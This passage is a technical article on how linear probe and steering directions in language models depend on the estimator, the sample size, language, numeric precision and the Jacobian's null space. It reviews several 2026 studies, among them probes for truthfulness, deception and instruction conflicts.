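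If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression and the discriminant have the same target. The log of the ratio of the two class densities at h is

½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀) − ½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) = (Σ⁻¹m)·h + constant

because hᵀΣ⁻¹h appears in both terms and cancels. With plenty of data and a small penalty, logistic regression therefore approaches Σ⁻¹m.

Researchers often have fewer examples than the hidden state has entries, so many directions can separate the training classes perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that in this case, logistic regression tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes as the penalty vanishes. A very large penalty instead keeps every p close to ½, and with classes of equal size the weights become proportional to m. A logistic-regression direction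 can therefore lie near the mean difference or far from it, depending on α.

The first principal component is the direction of greatest variation. It is computed without labels, so it captures the property only if the property is the main thing that varies. Some researchers make this more likely by computing it from the differences between matched pairs of texts.

### Weights that only cancel noise

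Neuroscientists encountered the gap between weights and mean differences when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large as the first's even though it records no brain signal, so a surgeon who read the weights as a map of brain function could operate in the wrong place.

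The same thing happens in a hidden state with two entries, where

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and m = (1, 0)

The property raises the first entry by 1 and leaves the second alone, but within each class the two entries rise and fall together. The inverse of Σ is [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]] divided by 0.19, so the discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.9). Its cosine with the mean difference is 1/√1.81, or 0.74. The second entry gets a large negative weight because it predicts most of the noise in the first.

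The table compares several directions in this example, assuming normal distributions and classes of equal size. Separation is the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations of the score. AUROC is the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Direction | Vector | Cosine with m | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
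| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Discriminant | (1, −0.9) | 0.74 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| First principal component | (0.75, 0.66) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Discriminant with the correction doubled | (1, −1.8) | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The mean difference and the vector in the last row classify equally well, although the cosine between them is only 0.49. The mean difference leaves the shared noise in the score, while the other vector subtracts twice as much as it should. Accuracy therefore can't be used to decide which of two directions is "the" direction of a concept.

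Multiplying the discriminant by the covariance undoes the correction: Σ(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which is parallel to m. Haufe and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. For a probe with weights w, they compute the activation pattern

a = Cov(h)w

where Cov(h) is the covariance of the hidden states over both classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one entry of the hidden state and the probe's score. The weights are a recipe for computing the score, and the pattern shows which entries rise and fall with it. In another of their two-channel examples, the optimal weights are (1, 2), so the channel without any class information gets twice the weight of the informative one. The pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly picks out the informative channel.

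The discriminant is parallel to the mean difference m only if multiplying m by Σ leaves its direction unchanged. This holds, for example, when all entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but there is no reason to expect it in a language model.

### 150 probes on two models

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the gap in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had each model reason step by step and saved its hidden states. They then inserted each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" if it was wrong.

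Mehrafarin and Konstas trained 150 penalised logistic regression probes to predict task labels, one for each of 25 tasks at each of three layers in LLaMA and Qwen. The probes worked fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.84 on LLaMA and 0.80 on Qwen at the middle of the three layers. The researchers then compared three vectors computed from the same training states: the probe's weights, its activation pattern and the difference of means.

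| Median cosine | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and activation pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The probe weights also varied more than the pattern or the mean difference when Mehrafarin and Konstas retrained each probe on overlapping subsets of the questions. For the weights, the least similar pair of versions had a median cosine of 0.82 on LLaMA and 0.84 on Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the pattern and the mean difference. They therefore built the directions for their interventions from class averages instead of probe weights.

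### How much of the 0.99 is algebra

The 0.99 looks like two methods independently arriving at the same direction, but most of it follows from how the pattern is defined. With equally large classes, as in these training sets, the covariance over both classes is Σ + ¼mmᵀ. Multiplying it by the discriminant gives

(Σ + ¼mmᵀ)Σ⁻¹m = (1 + ¼mᵀΣ⁻¹m)m

which is a multiple of m. For an exact discriminant, the cosine between pattern and mean difference is therefore 1 in every dataset.

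With least-squares regression, the pattern Cov(h)w is parallel to the difference between the class averages, m, even if the labels are shuffled at random and no longer have anything to do with the concept. This is because the regression weights w satisfy Cov(h)w = Cov(h, y), and Cov(h, y) is exactly ¼m when the label y is 0 or 1 in equally large classes.

Logistic regression needs one more step. At the minimum of its loss,

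¼m = Cov(h, p) + αw

if the penalty applies to the weights in these coordinates and leaves the offset free. With a negligible penalty, the covariance between the hidden states and the predicted probability is thus parallel to m. The activation pattern uses the raw score w·h in place of p. If the hidden states are jointly normal, covariances with the score and with p are proportional, since p is just a squashed version of the score. The cosine is then 1 again.

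So the algebra predicts a cosine near 1 for a lightly penalised probe on roughly normal data, whatever the labels mean. A heavy penalty would lower the cosine. In the two-entry example, it would push the weights to (1, 0) and the pattern to (1.25, 0.9), which has a cosine of 0.81 with the mean difference. The measured 0.99 therefore shows that the penalties and the shape of the data barely reduced the agreement in these 150 probes. It is not independent evidence that the mean difference is the true direction of "recovering". Running the same comparison with shuffled labels would show how much of the agreement depends on the real ones.

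The cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 are more informative because no identity fixes them. If κ is the ratio of the hidden states' largest variance along any direction to their smallest, the cosine between w and Cov(h)w is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ). A cosine of 0.30 therefore requires κ to be at least 42, and 0.23 requires at least 73. The low cosines reflect both how much the hidden states' variance differs across directions and how much of the probes' weight lies in low-variance directions.

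### Three directions for one conflict

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared the estimators on the safety question of whether a model follows the system prompt or the user when the two give contradictory instructions. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain English, and checked automatically which one the model followed. They then tried to predict the outcome from the hidden state at the last prompt token in Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the analysis on two other models.

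The baseline is a classifier trained on metadata alone: the type of conflict, the phrasing of each side's instruction, and which instruction came from the system. The table gives each method's peak balanced accuracy (the mean accuracy across the two classes) and the average absolute cosines between the directions at the last prompt token.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
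| Accuracy, metadata only | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, difference of means | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy, discriminant | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Cosine, difference of means and discriminant | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Cosine, difference of means and logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Cosine, logistic regression and discriminant | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |

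The mean difference and the discriminant come from the same labelled states, but they are almost as unrelated as two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space, which have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012.

The difference of means classifies no better than the metadata, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues are too generous in describing the three probes as equivalent classifiers. The model follows the system prompt much more often in some kinds of conflict than in others, so the difference-of-means direction probably reflects the kind of conflict as well as its outcome. For the discriminant, Balp-Straffon and colleagues added only 10⁻⁶ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix before inverting it. This lets the least variable directions dominate, so some of the disagreement may be estimation noise.

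In other datasets the estimators nearly agree. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means and found average cosines for compassion of 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. For honesty, the averages were 0.94 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen. The paper attributes the 0.80 to greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples in the Qwen model, where rotating the classifier's direction away from the mean difference improves classification more. The sentiment directions in GPT-2 small, which have a cosine of 0.99, fit this explanation because strongly emotional adjectives separate the positive toy reviews from the negative ones.

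Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because with ample data and no penalty, the angle between m and Σ⁻¹m doesn't depend on the length of m or, therefore, on how far apart the classes are. The penalty makes distance matter because, if m alone already separates the classes, cancelling noise requires larger weights but barely improves the predictions. A penalised probe then stays close to m.

### Which direction the model responds to

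The direction that best detects a property may not be the one that best changes the model's behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) cites two studies of truthfulness, by Li and colleagues and by Marks and Tegmark, in which steering with the difference of means worked better than steering with logistic-regression weights.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole range between the two kinds of direction. They used the family

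w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹m

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects fully for the covariance, and a large λ gives almost exactly m. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, they compared each direction as a probe and as a steering vector. To make the steering comparison fair, they chose strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally.

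The best probes lay near λ = τ and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached 0.60 to 0.89. The best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases.

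The size of the gap depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of m. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as m, and intermediate directions steered 27 to 56% better than m. But the sentiment probe was trained on longer texts than the steering prompts. With matched texts, the advantage of intermediate directions over m disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

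The assumption that behaviour responds only to the part of the push along m explains much of the pattern. A direction's effect should then be its cosine with m multiplied by how hard one can push along it before disturbing other predictions. At the probe end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 and the permitted push was 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for m, so the direction should steer about a third to two thirds as well as m. Across the family, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or higher in all six combinations of model and concept. The predicted effects were consistently too low for Gemma, so the part of the push perpendicular to m, or a part of m that does nothing, must also matter there.

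The difference of means isn't always the better method. Bajwa and Poesio used Llama-3.1-8B to study deception, awareness of high stakes and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was the better detector on new kinds of text, but steering with the difference of means had more influence on the model's judgement of a transcript. For sycophancy the pattern reversed. The choice of tokens may explain the reversal, because Bajwa and Poesio averaged the steering vectors over whole replies that differed mainly in the last word. The one logistic probe that learned which tokens to weight steered best.

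Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a separate logistic probe for each of four instruction conflicts and steered Llama with the average of the four directions. This raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt from 0.13 to 0.53. Steering with the discriminant, which separated the classes best, only reached 0.16. This is evidence against choosing a steering vector by its classification accuracy. They did not steer with the plain difference of means, m, so it remains unknown whether m would have done better.

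### Claims that need the estimator named

The claim that a property is linearly decodable usually survives a change of estimator. If the classes are normal with a shared covariance, the difference of means and the linear discriminant both beat chance whenever the class means differ. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect wrong medical answers in four models and found that the difference of means matched logistic regression. The first principal component is not guaranteed to beat chance, because it may follow another source of variation.

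Stronger versions of the claim depend more on the extraction method. The claim that the hidden state predicts the winner of an instruction conflict better than metadata does is true for the discriminant but false, or nearly false, for the difference of means. The layer where a property is most readable can also change with the method. On Llama, accuracy peaked at layer 14 for the difference of means, layer 20 for logistic regression and layer 26 for the discriminant.

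Accuracy rankings often stay the same when the extraction method changes, but not always. In the instruction conflicts, the models rank Llama, Qwen, gpt-oss with both logistic regression and the discriminant, but gpt-oss moves ahead of Qwen with the difference of means. In Bajwa and Poesio's results, with both logistic regression and the difference of means, averaging over all tokens beat using the last token for high stakes, and the last token did better for sycophancy. For deception on new texts, logistic regression did better with the average (0.72 against 0.57), but the best difference-of-means probe used the last token.

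A claim about a direction needs to name the estimator and, for a logistic probe, the penalty and any rescaling of the entries before training. A claim about the cosine between two concepts needs the same details. In the two-entry example, suppose a second concept has the mean difference (0, 1). The mean differences are perpendicular, which would suggest that the concepts are unrelated, but the discriminants are (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), whose cosine of −0.99 would suggest that they are nearly opposite.

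Covariance-adjusted cosines resolve this conflict. The adjusted cosine for probe weights, applied to the discriminants Σ⁻¹m and Σ⁻¹n, equals the adjusted cosine for the mean differences m and n, so both researchers would report −0.9. The agreement is exact only for true discriminants, and a heavily penalised logistic probe can still give a different value.

Some extraction procedures fix the cosine between directions in advance. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, for example, removes from each direction its components along the earlier ones, which makes any set of linearly independent directions perpendicular, including two that started at a cosine of 0.9. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness and then applied Gram–Schmidt to the probe directions. They found no absolute cosine above 0.069 between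 the resulting directions and took this as confirmation that the concepts are orthogonal inside the model. Only the cosines before orthogonalisation could support that claim, and even those would describe only the probe weights, since the cosines between mean differences might not be the same.

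## Whether fresh data give the same direction

Even with a fixed estimator, a direction depends on the texts used to estimate it. Researchers need to know how much the direction varies between samples of the same dataset before they can tell whether a change on new texts reflects sampling error or a difference in what those texts express.

### Split-half agreement and the noise ceiling

A researcher can randomly split the examples into two halves, compute a direction from each half and take the cosine between the two directions. The average cosine over many random splits is the split-half agreement, r.

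A simple model shows how r depends on the amount of data. A difference of means computed from n pairs equals the true difference m plus a sampling error. The error has an expected squared length of s/n, where s is the total variance of a single pair's difference. Errors from separate samples are independent, so in a space with many dimensions they are usually almost perpendicular to each other and to m. The dot product of the two estimates is then about ‖m‖², and each has a squared length of about ‖m‖² + s/n. The cosine between them is therefore

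r ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s/n) = n / (n + k), with k = s/‖m‖²

so k is the number of pairs at which two samples would agree at 0.5.

The full dataset has twice as many pairs as each half. Replacing n with 2n gives 2n/(2n + k), which equals

R = 2r / (1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown correction, published in 1910 for correlations between mental tests. R is the reliability of the full-sample direction, meaning the expected cosine between that direction and one from a new sample of the same size.

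If the halves' estimates have a cosine of 0.4, the reliability is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. Two teams measuring the same direction would then get estimates with a cosine of about 0.57, and could easily conclude that they had found two related but distinct directions. Each team's estimate would have a cosine of √0.57, or about 0.76, with the true direction.

The same reasoning applies to two different concepts A and B. If their true directions have cosine c, the attenuation rule predicts an observed cosine of about

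c · √(R_A · R_B)

The square root is the noise ceiling, the cosine to expect when the two true directions are identical. If both reliabilities are 0.57, an observed cosine of 0.5 implies a true cosine of about 0.88. The rule assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. If the same texts or speakers contribute to both, the errors can be correlated and push the observed cosine above the ceiling.

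Researchers also need to know what cosine similarity to expect by chance. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the standard figure for random directions in d dimensions, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016 to 0.020. But sampling errors are larger in some dimensions than in others. If they varied in only 25 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.2 regardless of d. Repeating the extraction with shuffled labels would measure the chance level for the data being used.

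### How many examples a direction needs

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tested reproducibility on 1,036 concepts. For each concept, such as honesty, language models wrote 1,000 stories that express it and 1,000 that express its opposite, in this case deception. The researchers then computed differences of means in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

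With 8 stories on each side, two separate samples gave directions with a typical cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. These directions still separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine reached 0.91 to 0.93 and the AUROC 0.985 to 0.997. Classification improves with fewer stories than the cosine does because most of the error in a direction is perpendicular to m. This error adds scatter to the scores but hardly changes the gap between the class averages.

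These figures fit the simple model closely. A cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 at n = 8 implies a k of about 9 to 12.5, which predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at n = 128. The Spearman–Brown correction is equally accurate on larger samples. Sets of 250 stories agreed at 0.988 to 0.990, from which the correction predicts 0.994 to 0.995 for sets of 500, matching the observed agreement.

For the larger sets, Scherbakov and colleagues kept each story together with its opposite, which starts from the same premise. This reduced k to about 3, so matching the stories seems to have removed roughly three quarters of the noise.

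A common shortcut is to compare the direction from a small subset with the direction from the full dataset, which overstates agreement because the full dataset includes the subset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does this across 36 datasets, with a reference direction from all 500 examples. Most datasets passed a cosine of 0.9 with 100 examples and 0.95 with 150, and the study concludes that about 150 are enough. In the simple model, a cosine of 0.95 with such a reference corresponds to only about 0.86 between directions from two separate samples of 150.

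Some concepts need much more data than others. Scherbakov and colleagues ranked concepts by how well separate samples agreed, and the rankings were similar across the three models, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. However, all three models processed the same stories, and the ranking partly reflects the wording. Directions converged more slowly when the two sides of a concept used similar words. Truthfulness versus lying was among the slowest 5% in every model.

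### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

Low reproducibility is a practical problem in languages with less data. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) studied sentiment in English and two West African languages, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language, native speakers wrote 100 pairs of messages, four pairs on each of 25 topics. In each pair, one message sounds pleased and the other annoyed. The study used AfroLlama, a model for African languages, and three versions of Google's Gemma 4.

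Said and colleagues used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement. They divided the fifteen topics into groups of seven and eight, computed a difference of means from each group, and averaged the cosine between the two over 100 random divisions. They kept all four pairs on a topic in the same group, because otherwise the two directions could agree by sharing topics. They read the hidden state either at the final token or as an average over all tokens (mean pooling). They also trained logistic-regression probes on the ten topics and tested them on the fifteen.

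The table gives the range over models. Mean pooling has no result for AfroLlama in Yoruba, for a reason that concerns sentence length.

| | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half agreement, final token | 0.737–0.870 | 0.589–0.762 | 0.101–0.399 |
| Split-half agreement, mean pooling | 0.463–0.789 | 0.424–0.609 | 0.271–0.347 |
| Probe accuracy, final token (chance 0.5) | 0.967–1.000 | 0.767–0.867 | 0.625–0.742 |
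| Tokens per word | 1.14 | 1.78–2.03 | 2.57–2.95 |

The probes beat chance in every language, model and readout. In the smallest Gemma model, the Yoruba probe was right 62.5% of the time, but the split-half agreement was only 0.101. The Spearman–Brown correction raises this to 0.18 for all fifteen topics, so a second team with fifteen new topics would probably find a direction almost perpendicular to the first. If the simple model holds, two samples would need about 600 topics each to agree at 0.9. That figure is very rough because the 95% interval for the split-half agreement runs from −0.10 to 0.30, but even the upper end implies more than 150 topics per sample. For English in the mid-sized Gemma model, about ten topics per sample would be enough.

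Mean differences were more reproducible than probe weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and readout with a usable layer, and the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them. For English in the mid-sized Gemma model, the final-token agreement was 0.877 for mean differences and 0.676 for probe weights. This fits the earlier finding that probe weights depend heavily on the noise in the data. But Said and colleagues chose the layers where mean differences agreed best and tried only one penalty strength, which may have favoured mean differences.

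Said and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with twenty different choices of the ten and fifteen topics, and the ranking of languages was much steadier than the values. With final tokens, English came first, Hausa second and Yoruba third in all 77 comparisons where every language had a usable layer. But the Yoruba value for the smallest Gemma model ranged from −0.117 to 0.275.

With mean pooling, the ranking held in only 56 of 65 comparisons. It can fail when the gaps between languages are too small compared with the noise, as they were for AfroLlama, whose mean-pooling values ranged from 0.184 to 0.505 for English, 0.304 to 0.467 for Hausa and 0.137 to 0.480 for Yoruba.

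The 77 comparisons are not independent replications, because they divide the same 25 topics in different ways and use the same messages for every model. New authors or new topics could change the ranking. The study also can't show why the languages differ. Yoruba words take the most tokens, but Yoruba also differs from English in its grammar and probably in how much of it was in the models' training data. Said and colleagues don't claim that the number of tokens causes the difference.

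### A reproducible direction can be the wrong one

High agreement shows that a procedure keeps finding the same direction, but that direction may not represent the intended concept. To check whether their sentiment direction reflected sentence length instead, Said and colleagues computed a second direction from pairs of long and short messages. They accepted a layer only if the absolute cosine between the two directions was below 0.15.

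Without this check, the best layer for AfroLlama in Yoruba with mean pooling had a split-half agreement of 0.943, higher than any value in the table. But its direction had a cosine of 0.997 with the length direction, so the procedure had found almost nothing but sentence length. No other layer passed the check. When Said and colleagues varied the cut-off between 0.10 and 0.25, either the chosen layer or whether any layer passed changed in 8 of the 24 combinations.

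Hausa and Yoruba also had human translations of the English messages, so directions from these can be compared with directions from native messages. For the largest Gemma model in Yoruba, the final-token cosine between the two directions was 0.240, but the noise ceiling was only 0.287, so most of the difference could be noise. For the smallest Gemma model in Hausa, the cosine was 0.464 and the ceiling 0.641, which leaves more room for a real difference, although the uncertainty is large.

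After the native messages were translated into English and back, the cosine with the original direction exceeded the ceiling in all fifteen comparisons. The two sets of messages have nearly the same content, so their errors are not independent, and exceeding the ceiling is a sign of those shared errors rather than of unusually strong agreement.

### Emotions and voices in a speech model

Shared errors can also make different concepts look alike. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, studied Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Kuli used recordings from ten speakers to compute differences of means for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise, each relative to neutral recordings. Kuli then built each direction separately from two groups of five speakers, so that no voice appeared on both sides of a comparison.

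Across the two groups, the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. For the happy direction, these values were 0.60 and 0.59. Because each direction's cosine with itself was only 0.60 to 0.65, the true cosines with surprise could be 0.9 or higher, even though a value of 0.6 would normally suggest that two emotions are related but clearly different. Sadness was the exception, with a cosine to itself that was 0.58 higher than its cosine to any other emotion.

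The cosines between emotions were about a third lower when the directions being compared came from separate speakers rather than the same ten. Kuli concludes that about a third of the apparent similarity came from speaker identity. This may be an overestimate, since averages over five speakers are also noisier than averages over ten. Applying the Spearman–Brown correction to the self-agreements suggests that the smaller groups alone would lower the cosines by about a fifth, so shared voices would account for closer to a sixth of the original similarity.

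On new speakers, a probe at the same layer distinguished anger, happiness and surprise with an accuracy of 0.68, where chance is 0.33, so the hidden states do contain information that separates the three emotions. Their mean differences are probably similar because each measures the change from neutral speech, and all three changes include a general rise in excitement. When Kuli steered Moshi towards anger or surprise, an emotion classifier gave the resulting speech a higher average score for happiness than for the intended emotion.

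In the story data, by contrast, two directions can have a much higher cosine and still differ by more than noise. The directions for warmth and empathy in Qwen3-8B have a cosine of 0.943, while directions computed from two halves of a single concept's data typically have a cosine above 0.99. Scherbakov and colleagues found that every concept's distance from its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

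The direction depends partly on who wrote the stories. Two language models each wrote half of them. Directions from one writer's stories classified the other's almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993, but the median cosine between the two writers' directions was only about 0.87, a gap that sampling noise can't explain. Leaving out a language or a genre changed the direction less, with cosines of about 0.95 and 0.92.

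Such comparisons are harder to interpret when the readout changes along with the data. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares steering vectors derived from different question sets for the same kind of prompt cue. Most had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, but the vector from the BBH benchmark matched none of them. That vector also came from layer 3, a very early layer, so either the questions or the layer could explain the mismatch.

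### Repeating a published analysis

A full replication tests more than the sample because it also depends on details the original paper may not state. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model learned to predict numbers from the same curve, and its hidden states traced a curved path as the mean of the numbers changed.

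Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise nine means between 300 and 700. Probes for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and each probe worked only on means close to its own. They also reported that one can estimate a probe without training it, by combining trained probes. For example, a weighted combination of probes such as those for 300 and 400 should point in nearly the same direction as the trained probe for 350.

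Another researcher later repeated the study and reproduced most of its results, including the curved path, the accuracy of the probes and the gradual change in their directions. But the cosines between estimated and trained probes were well below the published values. The replicator tried different kinds of probe, two layers, averages over five seeds and all four interpolation methods in the paper. None of these reproduced the published values, and neither did the study's released code. The replicator suspects that the public code lacks some step of the original analysis.

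The probe accuracies matched, so at least some of the numbers replicated, but one of the published patterns depended on the training method. Sarfati and colleagues reported that the number of dimensions the probes occupy rises through the network and drops at the last layer. The replicator found the same drop with the original optimiser, AdamW, but not with L-BFGS, another standard optimiser, which gave a low number of dimensions at every layer.

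### The same text with different rounding

Hidden states can differ even when the model and the text are the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Graphics processors often change the order when the batch size (the number of texts processed at once) changes. Number formats with fewer digits make the rounding coarser.

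Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect probes for film-review sentiment and spam in three models. The tests used batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in float32, the most precise format, and in the shorter float16 and bfloat16. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 typically moved a hidden state by about 1% of its length, about eight times as much as in float16. This ratio is expected because bfloat16 has three fewer binary digits of precision.

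If rounding shifts a hidden state by 1% of its length, the cosine between the two versions is still at least about 0.99995. The shift is larger relative to a difference of means, which is often much shorter than the hidden states. But Khatri found no consistent direction in the rounding errors, so they should mostly average out over many examples.

At the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed between settings, and accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points. By the twentieth generated token, 2.76% of classifications changed, mostly because the model had written different text. Rounding can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may then differ. In bfloat16, changing the batch size gave a quarter of the texts different tokens by the twentieth position. Classifications changed in 12.9% of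 cases where the tokens had diverged, compared with 0.15% where they matched. In float32, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 classifications.

Average accuracy hides most of this because flips in opposite directions cancel. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points. The probes' ranking of examples barely changed either, with AUROC shifting by at most 0.05 percentage points.

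Finer relations between hidden states were less stable. At the prompt, CKA between settings stayed at or above 0.995, so the overall pattern of similarities was almost identical. But with bfloat16, the overlap between an example's ten nearest neighbours in two settings was about 0.95, where 1 means the same ten. Neighbours at nearly equal distances can swap places even when the overall pattern barely changes.

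## What a steering effect does and does not show about a direction

Different estimators, example texts and prompt formats can give different vectors for the same concept, and a steering effect is not enough to choose between them. Suppose adding v to the hidden states makes a model more polite. Other vectors may have the same effect, and the model may not use any of them when nobody is steering it, so the effect does not establish that v is the model's politeness direction.

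### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose a network's output depends only on the first entry of a two-entry hidden state. Adding (1, 1) raises that entry by 1, and so does adding (1, −1). The two vectors are perpendicular, but they have the same effect on the output because they differ only in the second entry, which doesn't affect the output.

The general argument uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which the score of each possible next token changes with each entry of the hidden state. If o(h) is the list of scores, then for a small steering strength α,

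o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

If Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have the same effect to first order. The same is true of v plus any multiple of n. If n is perpendicular to v, adding a large enough multiple brings the cosine between the sum and v close to 0. The vectors n with Jn = 0 form the null space of J, which has dimension d minus the rank of J. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude from this that a steering vector cannot be uniquely determined from a model's outputs.

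In GPT-2 small, adding the same constant to every entry of a hidden state leaves the output unchanged. So if the entries of v average zero, adding a large multiple of the all-ones vector to v produces a vector that is almost perpendicular to v but has exactly the same steering effect.

That accounts for only one dimension out of 768, and it is less certain that models have a large null space. A model usually has far more possible next tokens (about 50,000) than hidden-state entries (2,000 to 8,000), so J has more rows than columns, and its shape doesn't limit its rank to less than d. Many directions may have a small effect rather than none.

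J also changes with the prompt. Two vectors are interchangeable on every prompt only if their difference lies in J's null space for every prompt. Adding a prompt can shrink the intersection of these null spaces but never enlarge it. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts would not help distinguish the vectors because all prompts test the same few dimensions, but they did not measure J to check this.

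The linear approximation fails when the push is large, and steering needs pushes large enough to change what the model writes. Suppose the readout is the first entry of the hidden state divided by the state's length, as in a normalisation step. At (1, 0), adding (0, t) has no first-order effect, so the approximation predicts that the readout stays at 1. The exact value is 1/√(1 + t²), which is 0.995 at t = 0.1, 0.71 at t = 1 and 0.32 at t = 3. The error grows roughly with the square of the push.

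### Perpendicular additions in two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v at the middle layer as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts. They then added random unit vectors perpendicular to v and compared the texts steered by the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts.

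Classifiers scored each text for the trait. The comparison uses Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, an absolute value below 0.2 is negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean differences ranged from 0.06 to 0.19 and averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

In a second test, Venkatesh and Kurapath replaced v with the first principal component of the same hidden states. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but |d| stayed below 0.27 for every trait and model. They take both results as evidence that very different vectors are equivalent in practice.

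The comparison is informative only if v itself changes behaviour, because any two vectors with weak effects will look equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but they report effect sizes between steered texts, not between steered and unsteered ones. The sentiment result on Llama, where the cosine was −0.54 and |d| was 0.19, is a reason to doubt that claim. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so they could equally have used the opposite vector, which has a cosine of +0.54 with v. By the linear approximation, that vector would push sentiment the other way from v, despite lying closer to it. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much.

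The length of v also matters, and the paper does not report it. If v has length 5, adding a perpendicular unit vector produces a vector whose cosine with v is 5/√26, or about 0.98, so the test compares two nearly identical vectors. If v has length 1, the cosine is about 0.71 and the test is harder to pass, but v may then be too short to steer the model at all.

A random vector perpendicular to v need not lie in the null space of J either. A vector in the null space would hardly move the next-token scores. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath gave v and a random perpendicular vector the same length and measured how far each moved those scores. The perpendicular vector moved them 85 to 105% as far as v did on Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far on Llama.

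They read this test as support, because the shift was 27 to 53% smaller than the distance between the scores under v and the scores under a random vector of the same length. But that second distance involves taking v away as well as adding the random vector. If v moves the scores by a, the random vector moves them by b, and the two shifts are roughly perpendicular, the distance is

√(a² + b²)

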